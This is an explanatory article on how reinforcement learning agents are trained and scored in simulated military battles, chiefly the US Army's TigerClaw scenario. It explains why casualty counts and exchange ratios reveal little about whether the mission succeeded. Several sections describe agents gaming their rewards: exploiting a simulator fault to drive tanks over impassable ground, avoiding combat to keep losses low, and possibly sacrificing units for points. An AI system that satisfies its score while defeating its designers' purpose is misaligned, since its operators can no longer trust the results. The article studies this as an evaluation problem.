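# Reinforcement learning agents in simulated military combat: what casualty-based metrics can and cannot show about the policies they learn

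## How combat agents learn and how their battles are scored

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a method of training software by trial and error. A program, which researchers call an agent, acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward after each action, and gradually changes its behaviour to collect more reward. In military research the environment is a simulated battle, in which agents move companies across a map, fly a fighter aircraft against an opponent or lead a squad towards an enemy position. The laboratories that build these agents mostly want them to help human commanders. An agent could propose a plan, or play the enemy against a plan that a commander's staff has written.

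Reinforcement learning came to military simulation from commercial games. In 2019 agents reached the highest competitive level in *StarCraft II*, a real-time strategy game, and defeated the world champions at *Dota 2*, a battle game between teams of five. The US Army's research laboratory then adapted *StarCraft II* and a military simulator to train an "artificial commander", as Goecks, Waytowich and colleagues (2021) describe in *On games and simulators as a platform for development of artificial intelligence*. Its scenario, TigerClaw, is a brigade-scale attack by a friendly Blue force on an opposing Red force.

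A combat agent's behaviour is encoded in the numerical weights of a neural network, and nobody can read it directly from them. Researchers therefore mostly report results, such as friendly units lost, enemy units destroyed, damage, battles won and distance covered. How much readers can infer about the agent's behaviour from these figures depends on the simulator, what the designers chose to reward, and the mission's purpose.

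### Simulators and wargames

Goecks and colleagues use "wargame" only for a largely manual strategy game that represents an armed conflict through rules, data and procedures, and that armed forces use for planning and for training officers. They define a simulator as a fully automated computer program, used for planning, that aims to reproduce the outcome of battles realistically. *AI and Wargaming* (Goodman, Risi and Lucas, 2020), a study for the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, uses "wargame" more broadly, for everything from seminar discussions to complex computer-assisted games in which the computer determines the result of each engagement.

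Whether people take part while the battle runs matters for learning. In *Estimating Relative Combat Effectiveness Using Simulations*, a paper from the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, Evensen, Halsør and Bentsen (2022) call a simulation closed-loop when it runs without human interaction, and human-in-the-loop when people command or operate some of the forces. A closed-loop simulation can run much faster than real time and repeat the same battle thousands of times, and RL depends on that speed. Goecks and colleagues simulated 12,800 battles a day, or 8 million training steps, and still found this too slow because their agents needed more than 40 million steps to reach satisfactory results.

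In the Norwegian wargames, officers command both sides. The losing team revises its tactics for the next run, and at some point umpires and players agree on whether Blue has accomplished its mission. A closed-loop simulation has no people in it to discuss the outcome, so somebody must write a formula in advance that defines a good battle.

The simulator's errors also affect any score. Evensen and colleagues note that models representing individual vehicles and soldiers tend to produce higher losses than history records, because they represent human behaviour and friction poorly and the simulated operation runs too smoothly. If the terrain model lacks small folds of ground, units cannot find cover, and long-range direct-fire weapons appear more effective than they are. The Norwegian researchers therefore put more confidence in a ranking of two forces on the same task than in an absolute figure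 for either. Likewise, a fall from four losses to two within one simulator is informative, but the figure of two is very weak evidence of how many losses to expect in a real battle.

### States, actions, rewards and policies

*Scaling Intelligent Agents in Combat Simulations for Wargaming* (Black and Darken, 2024) gives the standard formal description of how an agent interacts with a simulated battle. At each step *t*, the battle is in a state sₜ, which includes every unit's position, damage and remaining ammunition. The agent chooses an action aₜ, such as moving forward, halting or firing. The simulator then computes the new state sₜ₊₁, and the agent receives a reward rₜ₊₁. The agent chooses its actions according to a policy π(s, a), which gives the probability of taking action *a* in state *s*. In many combat simulators, the agent observes only part of the state because the fog of war hides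 enemy units that its own units cannot detect.

The reward function is the formula that turns events into points. In *AGAMOTTO* (2026), a prototype in which squads of about ten soldiers fight each other, the agent loses 5 points if the friendly squad dies, and the episode counts as failed.

Training does not aim at the largest reward on the next step. It aims at the largest expected return, the sum of all rewards still to come, with later rewards counting for less:

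Gₜ = rₜ₊₁ + γ rₜ₊₂ + γ² rₜ₊₃ + γ³ rₜ₊₄ + …

The discount factor γ, which lies between 0 and 1, affects which tactics an agent learns. Suppose that a designer deducts 10 points for every friendly unit lost and awards 10 for every enemy unit destroyed. In an assault, Blue loses one unit at once and destroys two Red units twenty steps later. With γ = 0.99, the later gain is worth 20 × 0.99²⁰, or about 16.4 points, and the assault yields a net gain of 6.4. With γ = 0.9, the later gain is worth only about 2.4 points, and the assault yields a net loss of 7.6. An agent trained with the second value will learn to avoid the attack, even though the penalty for losing a friendly unit is the same in both cases. An agent that seems cautious about casualties may therefore only be giving little weight to later rewards.

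Goodman and colleagues point out that a force may have to accept immediate losses for a later advantage, for instance to take an important location, and that a running score based on casualties and territory can then lead a learner away from final victory. Rewarding only victory at the end gives the agent almost nothing to learn from during its first thousands of battles, when it still fights badly. Designers therefore add small intermediate rewards, which is called reward shaping. *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026), a study of agents that protect computer networks, restates the condition under which these additions leave the best policy unchanged: the extra reward must equal the difference in some potential function between successive states. If the potential is nearness to an objective, a unit gains a point by moving one kilometre closer and, leaving discounting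 aside, loses it by moving one kilometre back. A bonus for each advance with no deduction for a retreat violates the condition, and the agent can collect points by moving back and forth.

### Losses, damage, victories and distance

The most common measure is the number of units lost on each side. A unit is an individual soldier in *AGAMOTTO*, but in the Army's version of *StarCraft II* it is a symbol on the map that stands for a company. An average loss of half a unit per battle could therefore mean half a soldier or half a company, so figures from different simulators should not be compared directly.

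Casualty counts also depend on when a unit is considered lost. Hughes (1992), in *The Value of Warship Attributes in Missile Combat*, counts ships put out of action rather than ships sunk, because sinking a ship takes roughly two to four times as much ordnance as disabling it. A disabled ship poses no threat for the rest of the battle but may return after repairs, so Hughes treats sinkings as a measure of strategic success. Damage scores avoid this threshold by adding up partial harm, but they give two tanks at half strength the same total as one wreck and one untouched tank, even though in many games both half-strength tanks can keep firing.

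Win rate, the share of battles that end in victory, is often closer to the mission than casualty counts are. But many simulations end a battle by a breakpoint rule, which Evensen and colleagues describe in two variants. Under the absolute rule, a side is beaten once it has lost a certain percentage of its initial force. Under the proportional rule, it is beaten once the other side outnumbers it by a certain ratio. A win rate computed this way is still a measure of casualties. When victory means holding ground, the win rate adds information that losses do not contain. Atlatl, the combat model that Black and Darken use, combines both kinds of measure in one score for kills, losses and holding urban areas.

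Distance is the least consistently defined of the usual measures, since researchers use the word for at least three quantities. A Blue unit might, for example, have to seize a bridge 10 km away while a Red company watches from a hill to one side.

- **Distance travelled** grows with every movement. A unit that drives in circles scores as well as one that advances, and if the designer makes distance a cost, the cheapest behaviour is to stay put.
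- **Distance remaining to the goal** rewards progress towards the bridge, whether or not the company on the hill has a clear shot. If the designer charges it at every step, as Goecks and colleagues did in one of their reward functions, it rewards haste as well, because each step spent far from the goal costs points.
- **Distance to the enemy** has no connection with the bridge at all. A reward for small values draws the unit towards the hill, and a reward for large values keeps it out of range.

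An agent may perform well on one of these and badly on the other two, so a column of distances in a results table is hard to interpret unless readers know which distance was measured.

### Exchange ratios

Counts of losses on the two sides are often easier to compare as a ratio. The loss exchange ratio is the simplest:

Loss exchange ratio = Red units lost ÷ Blue units lost

It takes no account of how large each force was to begin with. The fractional exchange ratio, which some analysts call the force exchange ratio, divides each side's losses by its starting strength first:

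Fractional exchange ratio = (Red units lost ÷ Red starting strength) ÷ (Blue units lost ÷ Blue starting strength)

The two ratios can favour different sides. Suppose Blue starts a battle with 10 units and Red with 20, and Blue loses 4 and Red 6. The loss exchange ratio is 6 ÷ 4 = 1.5, which favours Blue. But Blue has lost 40 per cent of its force and Red 30 per cent, so the fractional exchange ratio is 0.30 ÷ 0.40 = 0.75. Hughes reads a value below one as an advantage for the other side, in this case Red. If losses continue in the same proportion, Red will have 5 units left when Blue has lost all 10.

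Both ratios behave badly when friendly losses are small. The following figures keep Red's losses at 6 and vary only Blue's.

| Blue units lost | Loss exchange ratio | Fractional exchange ratio | Red losses minus Blue losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 1.5 | 4 |
| 1 | 6 | 3 | 5 |
| 0 | undefined | undefined | 6 |

From the second row to the third, one more surviving Blue unit doubles both ratios but changes the difference in losses by only one. Averaging over many battles reduces this problem but does not remove it. If Red loses 6 units in each of ten battles and Blue loses one unit across all ten, the ratio of the averages is 60, and losing one more Blue unit would lower it to 30. Well-trained agents tend to lose few units, so a very high ratio may depend on one or two events. The ratio also does not measure how much fighting took place. A Blue force that destroys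 one Red unit at long range, loses nothing and then stops has an unbounded exchange ratio, even though 19 of 20 Red units remain. Reporting the two loss figures separately, with their spread across battles, avoids most of these problems.

Historical evidence nevertheless supports the use of exchange ratios. Evensen and colleagues cite data in which successful forces almost always lost a smaller percentage of their strength than their opponents, whether they attacked or defended, and conclude that the loss exchange ratio is a well-founded measure of combat effectiveness. Because this finding concerns percentages, it supports the fractional ratio better than the raw one. It also comes from battles that human commanders fought for some purpose other than a good ratio. The correlation may not hold when a learning algorithm directly optimizes the ratio or its components, because the algorithm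 may find ways to improve the figure that no historical commander had reason to try. Evensen and colleagues themselves consider the ratio of limited use for understanding the course of a battle, and warn against drawing conclusions from kill tables alone.

### The same number as reward and as evaluation

During training, a quantity such as friendly losses can enter the reward function and shape the policy. Afterwards, researchers usually freeze the policy, play a series of complete battles (rollouts) with it, and count friendly losses again to measure how good the policy is.

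When the same casualty count is used to train an agent and to score it, a low count is evidence that training worked. This is a useful finding because training often fails, and comparison with a baseline (a human, scripted or random player in the same scenario) gives an idea of how far it succeeded. The count provides very little information about whether the designers rewarded the right thing. If one agent loses 10 points for every friendly casualty and another loses 1, the first will probably bring more of its units home. That difference reflects the designers' choice of weights and does not show that the first agent is the better commander.

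*Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* notes that evaluating agents by the reward they collect in an episode provides no external frame of reference, which makes agents trained on different reward functions hard to compare. The same problem applies to simulated combat. A researcher who trains an agent on kills and losses could also check whether Blue holds the bridge at the end, how much ammunition it has left, or whether an experienced officer would accept the plan. These tests are imperfect, but an agent that has learned its reward function well can still fail them.

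Many reward functions combine casualties with ground gained, but the published comparison may show only casualties. A good casualty figure could then reflect better tactics, or the agent may have given up ground to achieve it. Readers can tell which only if the paper reports all the reward components side by side.

### Commander's intent and measures of effectiveness

An army should ask for what the commander wants the operation to achieve. *Mission Command* (2019), the US Army's doctrine publication on command and control, defines the commander's intent as a short, clear statement of why the force is carrying out the operation and what end state it should reach. The end state is the set of conditions the commander wants to exist when the operation ends, described as the state of the friendly force in relation to the enemy, the terrain and the civilian surroundings. The statement may also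 list key tasks that the whole force must perform to reach that end state, such as controlling a piece of terrain. All this should fit into a brief paragraph that soldiers two levels further down can remember.

Intent matters most when the plan stops working. A subordinate may then depart from orders that no longer suit the situation, within limits set by the intent. The manual illustrates this with letters that the Union generals Ulysses Grant and William Sherman exchanged in April 1864. Grant asked Sherman to break up the Confederate army under Joseph Johnston, get into the interior of the enemy's country and damage its war resources, but left the method to him. Sherman replied with a plan and stated its purpose in his own words, which was to keep Johnston too busy to send any part of his command against Grant or Nathaniel Banks, another Union general. Sherman could have achieved that with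 heavy or light losses, so a count of the dead on both sides would not show whether Johnston had sent troops elsewhere.

Military doctrine has terms for this gap. *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Operation Assessment* (2026), the ALSSA Center's manual for all the main US services, separates measures of performance from measures of effectiveness. A measure of performance gauges how well a force executes an action ("Are we doing things right?"), while a measure of effectiveness tracks change in the state of the surroundings over time ("Are we doing the right things?"). According to the manual, completing a task does not prove an operation effective, because the task may have been the wrong one, the force may have performed it poorly, or the enemy may have countered it. Its examples of performance include friendly sorties flown against approved targets near a city, and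 its examples of effectiveness include changes in the number of enemy combat patrols near the same city and in the number of improvised bombs on the main supply route. The ALSSA Center adds that staffs usually find it simple to choose the correct measures of performance but hard to choose the correct measures of effectiveness.

Where casualties belong in this scheme is debatable. Evensen and colleagues list the number of enemy targets destroyed as a measure of performance, but count the ability to inflict more losses than one suffers as a measure of effectiveness, alongside mission accomplishment and the ability to take and hold territory. The second classification suits an operation meant to wear down the enemy. In an operation meant to seize a crossing, delay an advance or tie down a force like Johnston's, a favourable exchange ratio may help without being the goal. The Norwegian researchers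 themselves first ask whether a force accomplished its task, and only then apply further criteria, such as losing no more than 40 per cent of its strength.

Casualties have become the standard proxy metric, an easily counted stand-in for the thing one wants to know. Simulators already record each unit hit or destroyed, so the count takes no extra work and needs no panel of judges. It gives the learning algorithm frequent feedback and allows comparison between a neural network, a scripted opponent and a human player, even if their plans were quite different. Friendly deaths also matter in themselves, since a commander who reaches the same objective with fewer of them has done better by almost any military or moral standard. Expert judgement, the main alternative, is slow and expensive. The ALSSA Center accepts it as a source that can capture complexities that numbers leave out, but warns that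 it carries a higher risk of bias. Only a few projects have tried it on machine-made behaviour, among them the US planning programmes RAID and CADET and some studies in which instructor pilots rated air combat agents.

The risk in training on a proxy is specification gaming, which means earning a high reward in a way that satisfies the formula but defeats its designer's purpose. The agent need not intend to cheat, because the algorithm raises the score by any means the simulator and reward function allow. Sometimes the simulator is faulty. In early experiments by Goecks and colleagues, the agent sent armoured units across terrain that was supposed to be impassable. In other cases the simulator works as designed but the reward is badly weighted. Goodman and colleagues caution that when wargame designers convert every feature of an outcome into victory points, a poor balance between them can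 produce implausible behaviour. For example, if the reward function penalises friendly losses heavily and gives little reward for taking the objective, a force that stays out of range for the whole battle will score fairly well. It will also record zero friendly losses, the same as a force that took the objective unharmed. Goecks and colleagues report that, in their experience, specification gaming often goes unnoticed during training and is discovered only when somebody closely examines what the trained agent does.

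## The TigerClaw mission in StarCraft II and OpSim

The US Army Research Laboratory began training an "artificial commander" in the year to October 2020, in a project that looked ahead to AI support for army planning by 2035. Narayanan, Vindiola and colleagues published the first results in May 2021 in *First-Year Report of ARL Director's Strategic Initiative (FY20‒23)*, and Goecks and colleagues extended them later that year. Both studies used the TigerClaw mission in two simulators, the commercial game *StarCraft II* and the military planning tool OpSim.

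### The purpose of the attack

Experts with professional military experience wrote TigerClaw at the Captain's Career Course at Fort Benning, Georgia. A Blue task force attacks across the Thar Thar Wadi, a dry riverbed that vehicles can cross at only a few points. It must destroy the Red defenders and seize an objective called Lion so that the division's main attack can pass through to the east. *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents for Command and Control* (Dabholkar, Hare et al., 2023) describes Blue as a supporting effort that prepares a forward passage of lines, in which one force moves through another's positions to continue the attack.

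The main force does not appear in either simulator. Blue's success depends on whether that force would find the riverbed crossings open and whether enough defenders would remain to fire on them. Blue's losses matter to the soldiers concerned and affect what Blue can do afterwards, but limiting them is not the purpose of the operation.

Blue consists mainly of tanks and Bradley infantry fighting vehicles, supported by mortars, scouts and attack helicopters. Red has mechanized infantry, artillery, anti-tank missiles and helicopters. *COA-GPT* (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024) lists 16 Blue units and 17 Red ones for the *StarCraft II* version. The laboratory's documents are inconsistent about what a unit represents. Goecks and colleagues describe company-sized units, but Narayanan and colleagues award points by the platoon. A US tank company has 14 tanks and a tank platoon has four, so the loss of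 one tank unit could mean the loss of 14 tanks or four.

### Three ways to score 160 points

Because *StarCraft II* is a science-fiction game, the researchers had to adapt it. They redrew a map to resemble the area of operations and turned the game's units into rough equivalents of tanks, infantry and helicopters. They took weapon ranges from open sources and speeds from the operation order. For damage and health they used estimates, chosen so that the fight would challenge both sides. Loss figures from this version therefore depend partly on that choice.

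The researchers also replaced the game's own scoring system. Blue gains 10 points when a unit crosses the riverbed and loses 10 when a unit retreats back over it. It gains 10 points for each Red unit it destroys and loses 10 for each unit of its own that Red destroys. The total for a battle is:

Score = 10 × (crossings − retreats + kills − losses)

Since all four events have the same weight, very different battles can have the same score. The three invented battles below are possible with 16 Blue and 17 Red units, and none includes a retreat.

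| Battle | Crossings | Kills | Losses | Score | Red units left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most of Blue crosses under fire | 12 | 8 | 4 | 160 | 9 |
| Blue destroys nearly all of Red | 4 | 16 | 4 | 160 | 1 |
| All of Blue crosses without fighting | 16 | 0 | 0 | 160 | 17 |

The battle in which Blue destroys nearly all of Red serves the mission best. Only four Blue units have crossed, but one Red unit is left to oppose the main force, and the rest of Blue can follow. When most of Blue crosses under fire, the outcome depends on which nine Red units survive. If they include the artillery and the anti-tank missiles, the main force may come under heavy fire at the crossings. When all of Blue crosses without fighting, the mission fails because the main force would face all the original defenders.

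Ranking these battles by Blue's losses alone would put them in the wrong order, because Blue lost nothing in the failed mission and four units in each of the other two. Red's losses are a better measure, since defeating the defenders is part of the task. But they don't show who holds Lion, and the published formula has no term for Lion either.

The tie does not hold exactly during training, because the agent discounts later rewards. Crossing a riverbed usually takes less time than destroying 16 units, so discounting tends to favour crossing and leaving Red intact.

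The deduction for retreats keeps a unit from collecting points by driving back and forth over the riverbed. Narayanan and colleagues describe the deduction in their text but leave it out of their table of rewards, while Goecks and colleagues include it.

Later users of the map changed the definition of success. In *Data-Driven Distributed Common Operational Picture from Heterogeneous Platforms using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Blue wins by killing 80 per cent of the Red force, which would be 14 of 17 units. Of the three battles above, only the one in which Red was nearly destroyed would count as a win. That result happens to fit the mission, but under this rule Blue could also win without sending any units across the riverbed.

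### The trained agent and the human player

Goecks and colleagues trained their *StarCraft II* agent with an algorithm called asynchronous advantage actor-critic, or A3C. It has two parts that learn together. The actor is the policy, which chooses actions. The critic estimates how much reward is still to come from the present state. After each action the algorithm compares what happened with what the critic expected:

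Advantage = reward received + estimated value of the new state − estimated value of the old state

Suppose the critic predicts 50 more points from the present position. A unit then crosses the riverbed, which earns 10 points, and the critic predicts 48 more from the new position. Ignoring discounting, the advantage is 10 + 48 − 50 = 8. Because the advantage is positive, the algorithm makes that action more probable in similar situations; a negative advantage would make it less probable. "Asynchronous" means that several copies of the agent, here 20, fight separate battles at the same time and update a shared network.

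The agent trained on 8,000 battles against a bot that followed hand-written rules. The researchers then ran 100 rollouts with the trained agent and compared them with random play and with 10 battles by a human player. The agent's average score was comparable to the human's, though slightly higher, and it lost fewer Blue units.

This is good evidence that the agent learned something, since it beat random play on the measure it was trained on. The comparison with a human is much weaker. Ten battles leave a wide margin of error. If the human's losses varied from battle to battle with a standard deviation of two units, the average would be uncertain by about 0.6 units. Goecks and colleagues also do not describe the player's experience of the game or of tactics. Blue units in this version neither attack nor return fire without an order, so a player who is slow to give orders can lose units for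 reasons that have little to do with tactical judgement.

The amount of training is also unclear. The laboratory ran 12,800 battles and 8 million steps a day, or 625 steps per battle. At that rate, 8,000 battles make only 5 million steps, but its agents needed at least 40 million. Each of the 20 copies may have fought 8,000 battles, which would make 100 million steps in all.

Red's behaviour may also have made the task easier. The researchers could control Red with a script or with the game's built-in bot, ordered to make an all-out attack. In the reported test, the opponent was a built-in bot. If that bot attacked, Blue could score kills as Red approached, without having to force a defended crossing. In later experiments on the map, Goecks and Waytowich had Red move to fixed positions and defend the crossings.

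A year later, the same laboratory got a very different result in *Learning to Guide Multiple Heterogeneous Actors from a Single Human Demonstration* (Waytowich, Hare and colleagues, 2022). It trained agents with the same score and algorithm for about 112,000 battles. Some learned by A3C alone, while others followed a curriculum taken from one recorded human battle. An agent on the curriculum first took over near the end of the recording, where a few good actions were enough to finish the fight. Whenever it did about as well as the human, the starting point moved further back. The table compares agents that received an image of the battlefield as input, and its fourth row gives the score calculated from the published losses.

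| Average per battle | Human | A3C with curriculum | A3C alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue units lost | 2.80 | 2.94 | 13.57 |
| Red units lost | 17.00 | 13.17 | 15.02 |
| Loss exchange ratio | 6.1 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| Points from kills and losses | 142 | 102 | 15 |
| Distance travelled by tanks (map units) | 597 | 2,281 | 1,381 |
| Tank health remaining | 29% | 36% | 5% |

The agent trained by A3C alone lost almost five times as many units as the human, although it had fought many more battles than the 2021 agent. This may be because the 2022 agents sent units to one of nine areas of the map, while the 2021 agent could choose much finer coordinates, or because the human player was better than the one in 2021. A claim that an agent performs about as well as a human on TigerClaw is not very informative unless readers know who the human was and how well that person played.

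Waytowich and colleagues conclude that the agent with the curriculum matched the human expert, which the results support for Blue losses but not for Red losses. The human's average of 17.00 means that Blue destroyed the entire Red force in every battle, while the agent left about four Red units alive. This may be the most important difference in the table for a main force waiting to cross, but its effect depends on which units survived, which the total doesn't show. Four scattered infantry units might hardly delay the main force, while two artillery units, an anti-tank unit and a helicopter unit could delay it for hours.

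The health figures include damage to surviving units, which the loss count leaves out. The human lost fewer than three of 16 units, yet the nine tank units finished with 29 per cent of their health on average. Even if every lost unit was a tank unit, the surviving tanks had only about 42 per cent left. This damage would matter to a commander who had to hold Lion against a counter-attack. The agent with the curriculum kept its tanks in slightly better condition but moved them almost four times as far. The researchers note that so much movement could mean higher fuel use, which the score does not take into account.

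Score and losses did not improve together in later work on the mission either. Goecks and Waytowich tested plans that scored higher than these agents but lost more Blue units.

### Fewer losses in OpSim

OpSim comes from Cole Engineering Services and connects to the software the Army uses in its command posts. Staffs can use it to rank plans by casualties, equipment losses, ammunition and fuel. OpSim had no interface for learning agents, so the researchers added one. The agent receives 17 kinds of information, such as damage, ammunition, visible enemies and the distance and direction to a goal. It can order units to move, change speed, halt, fire or call for artillery support.

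Goecks and colleagues used a different reward from the one in *StarCraft II*:

| Event | Points |
|---|---|
| Red unit damaged | +0.5 |
| Red unit destroyed | +1.0 |
| Blue unit damaged | −0.5 |
| Blue unit destroyed | −1.0 |
| Every step | −0.01 for each kilometre from the goal |

The agent trained on 212,000 battles in 44 hours with A2C, a version of A3C in which the parallel copies update the network together. The baseline was a rule-based commander that military experts had written from doctrine. In 100 rollouts, the trained agent lost a tenth as many units as the baseline and destroyed more than 1.5 times as many.

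| Average per battle | Rule-based commander | Trained agent |
|---|---|---|
| Blue units lost | about 4 | 0.4 |
| Red units lost | 5.4 | 8.4 |
| Loss exchange ratio | about 1.35 | 21 |
| Red losses minus Blue losses | about 1.4 | 8.0 |

The exchange ratio rises almost sixteenfold. Blue's average loss of 0.4 units per battle amounts to 40 units over 100 battles, so one or two losses do not determine the ratio, but it is still sensitive to small changes in that average. Narayanan and colleagues had reported an average of 0.5 Blue losses after a shorter training run, which would lower the ratio from 21 to 16.8 if Red's losses were unchanged.

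Calculating the fractional exchange ratio requires each side's starting strength. *Peering Through the Fog of War* (Park, Logie and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up study in OpSim, lists 13 units for each side. If the sides were also equal in 2021, the fractional ratios equal the raw ones, because the starting strengths cancel out. Assuming 13 units each, Blue's losses fell from about 31 to 3 per cent of its force, and Red's rose from 42 to 65 per cent, which would leave four or five Red units after an average battle.

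A difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance, but the trained agent may not account for all of it. Goecks and colleagues also report an average reward for a "Red Force policy", which suggests that a second learning agent led Red during training. They do not say who led Red in the 100 test battles. If a poorly trained agent led Red in those battles, and the rule-based Blue commander had faced a better opponent, part of the improvement came from a weaker enemy. Park and colleagues later tested their Blue agent against a human-written plan for Red, because two agents that adapt to each other are harder to analyse.

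The 2021 results for OpSim consist of losses, average rewards and pictures of one battle. They include no figure for how often Blue crossed the riverbed or took Lion. The rule-based commander may have lost four units because it fought badly, or because it kept advancing toward the objective as its doctrine required.

### Distance and an unexplained reward

The distance term could have strongly affected the agent's behaviour. At 10 km from the goal, the agent loses 0.01 × 10 = 0.1 points per step, so ten steps at that distance carry a 1-point penalty, the same as losing a company or platoon. According to Park and colleagues, 950,000 battles took 285 million steps, or 300 steps per battle, and the operation lasts five simulated hours, so ten steps represent about ten minutes.

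A Blue force that stayed 10 km from the goal for a whole battle would lose 30 points, compared with only 13 for losing all 13 of its units. The published weights therefore give the agent a strong incentive to move towards the goal and make casualties secondary. If the simulator applies the distance penalty to each unit separately, that incentive is up to 13 times stronger.

However, the reported average rewards do not fit these weights. At the checkpoint that Goecks and colleagues tested, Blue's average reward was 195 and Red's was −317. Blue's kills minus its losses in the test battles account for only 8.4 − 0.4 = 8 points. Rewards for damage cannot explain the difference if the simulator counts damage to each unit only once. A unit in OpSim is fully capable, damaged or destroyed, so even if Blue first damaged and then destroyed all 13 Red units, it would earn 13 × 1.5 = 19.5 points, and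 the distance term can only reduce that total.

Red's average helps to narrow down the problem. Suppose that the Red agent trained on the same formula with the sides exchanged, so that Red lost whatever Blue gained from damage and destruction. If *E* is Blue's net gain from these events, then:

195 = *E* − Blue's distance cost

−317 = −*E* − Red's distance cost

Neither distance cost can be negative, so *E* must lie between 195 and 317, which is 24 to 40 times the 8 points that the unit losses explain. In the first-year report, Narayanan and colleagues give averages of 200 for Blue and −322 for Red, which add up to −122, as the other pair does. The mirrored formula would produce the same total if *E* changed slightly between the two training runs and the combined distance cost stayed the same.

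The project's reports do not explain the gap, but at least two explanations are consistent with them. The simulator may have given points for a destroyed unit at every step after its destruction, so an early kill kept adding to the score for the rest of the battle. Or it may have rewarded the destruction of individual vehicles, since one unit contains several vehicles and Park and colleagues describe their later reward as based on equipment losses. Narayanan and colleagues also mention "no goal reward updates" before their final training run, but these cannot explain an average of 195 because they would not add positive points under either of two possible readings. The phrase could mean that they removed the reward for approaching the goal, or that they changed the reward for units that had no goal. The second reading is more likely because Park and colleagues later penalized units without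 a goal for moving.

The gap affects how the casualty result should be interpreted. If the penalty for a lost unit was actually 1 point, the reward strongly favored speed and gave little incentive to protect the force, so a loss of only 0.4 units would be a surprising tactical success. If the penalty averaged 24 to 40 points, it equaled the penalty for 240 to 400 steps at 10 km, which is most of a battle or more than a whole one, and low losses would be roughly what the reward was designed to produce.

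### Which units did the fighting

Goecks and colleagues watched the trained agent's battles and found that it had learned to engage Red only with its tank and fighting infantry companies, which have Blue's most lethal ground vehicles, Abrams tanks and Bradleys. It kept its more vulnerable units away from Red.

This tactic is easy to justify, because commanders normally avoid exposing scouts or mortars to tanks. But it also automatically lowers the loss count, because a unit that never comes within range cannot be lost. Supporting units can still be useful from a distance. Artillery can suppress the defenders of a crossing while the tanks go over, and scouts can find out which crossing has the weakest defence. But a force can lose 0.4 units per battle whether its supporting units do this work or sit idle. The totals could not have revealed the tactic, but a table of losses, shots and kills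 for each type of unit would have shown most of it.

The follow-up study provides a useful comparison. Park and colleagues warn that a reward for destroying the enemy combined with a penalty for losses can teach an agent to avoid combat altogether, depending on how it weighs risk against benefit. They therefore took goal locations from the operation order, penalized distance from them, and scaled every part of the reward to lie between −2 and 2. Training ran for about two weeks, and the researchers watched the policy at several stages:

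- **After 30,000 battles**, the agent attacked with Apache helicopters. Blue's units did not reach their goals.
- **After 420,000 battles**, a tank company advanced on Red's headquarters and called for artillery fire, while the helicopters continued to attack.
- **After 950,000 battles**, a tank company took a northern route to avoid detection and destroy Red's artillery early. The human plan had used a different route and different timing.

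In ten test runs of the final policy, Blue destroyed the whole Red force. Most of Blue remained fully capable, with losses below 20 per cent among the scouts and one tank platoon, and the researchers report that Blue's units reached their objectives. This is much stronger evidence about the mission than the 2021 figures, because it covers objectives reached as well as losses. The results still come from one scenario with fixed terrain and forces.

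In the early stage with the helicopters, Red's losses would have shown that the agent was learning to fight, but not that Blue was failing to take any of its objectives. The agent also learned different tactics for the same mission in the two studies. In 2021 it fought with ground units alone, and in 2022 it led with helicopters and used artillery. Both policies kept Blue's losses low, so a reader who saw only that figure could not tell them apart.

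### Tanks on impassable ground

In early experiments by Goecks and colleagues, a simulator fault let armoured units cross impassable terrain. They do not say which simulator had the fault or exactly where the units crossed. The main obstacle on the TigerClaw map is the riverbed. The mission is difficult because there are few crossing points, so Red knows where Blue must come and can concentrate its fire there. Tanks that could drive over the riverbed anywhere would avoid that problem.

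This exploit would not have been visible in casualty figures and might even have improved them. An agent that goes around the defended crossings should lose fewer units, approach Red from an unexpected side and reach its goal sooner, which would improve every measure in the reward. An unusually good result might make a careful researcher suspicious, but the researcher couldn't distinguish the exploit from a brilliant manoeuvre without plotting the routes on a map. Goecks and colleagues came to regard visualization tools as essential for finding such unintended behaviour.

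The fault was probably not isolated. Park, Vindiola and colleagues (2022) report in *Deep reinforcement learning to assist command and control* that their agent discovered and exploited weaknesses in the design of the project's wargaming simulator. They see this as a benefit because the discoveries helped them improve the simulator, and it is, as long as someone finds the exploit before anyone uses the score to judge a plan.

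### Sacrifice and human-like strategy

Goecks and colleagues worried that learned policies are "willing to sacrifice assets" for a higher reward by the end of the battle, which a human commander might find unacceptable. They tried to prevent this by penalizing losses, but found the penalty hard to balance against the other goals in the reward.

Under the published weights for *StarCraft II*, a unit that crosses the riverbed and is then lost earns 10 − 10 = 0 points, the same as a unit that never moves. If the crossing unit destroys one Red unit before it is lost, Blue gains 10 points overall. In OpSim, Blue may lose up to 30 points for a unit that stays 10 km from its goal for the whole battle, but 1 point for a destroyed unit. If the distance penalty stops when a unit is destroyed, the agent scores higher by losing a slow unit early than by leaving it behind. Goecks and colleagues do not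 say whether the penalty stops.

Casualty figures come closer to revealing sacrifice than any other behaviour the researchers describe. A high loss count is a reason to look for it, but a low average can hide it, because 0.4 losses per battle could mean that various units died by bad luck in 40 battles out of 100, or that the agent used the same scout as bait in those 40. Counting losses by unit type would help to distinguish the two cases. In the 2022 *StarCraft II* experiments by Waytowich and colleagues, the scout of the agent trained by A3C alone finished with an average of 0.00 per cent of its health. Blue has only one scout unit on this map, so it must have died in practically every test battle. With the human in command, it kept about 22 per cent. The difference does not prove that the agent gave the scout up for points, since that agent lost most of its other units too, but researchers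 can use it to choose which recordings to watch.

Casualty figures cannot show whether a sacrifice was justified. Commanders sometimes accept the loss of a small unit to save a larger one or to hold a crossing for another hour. An officer would judge that decision by what the commander knew at the time and what the loss achieved, and a count of destroyed units includes neither.

The laboratory's documents also differ on how closely the agents' strategies resemble human ones. Narayanan and colleagues concluded that some of the strategies, especially in *StarCraft II*, were comparable to those of a competent human player. Their published comparison for *StarCraft II* covers only total reward and Blue casualties, and equal scores do not imply similar strategies, as the three battles worth 160 points show. A few months later, Goecks and colleagues were more careful, calling it an open question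 how human-like the learned strategies are and how human-like they need to be. An unfamiliar plan may be better than the one in the manual, and the northern route interested the researchers because it departed from the human plan.

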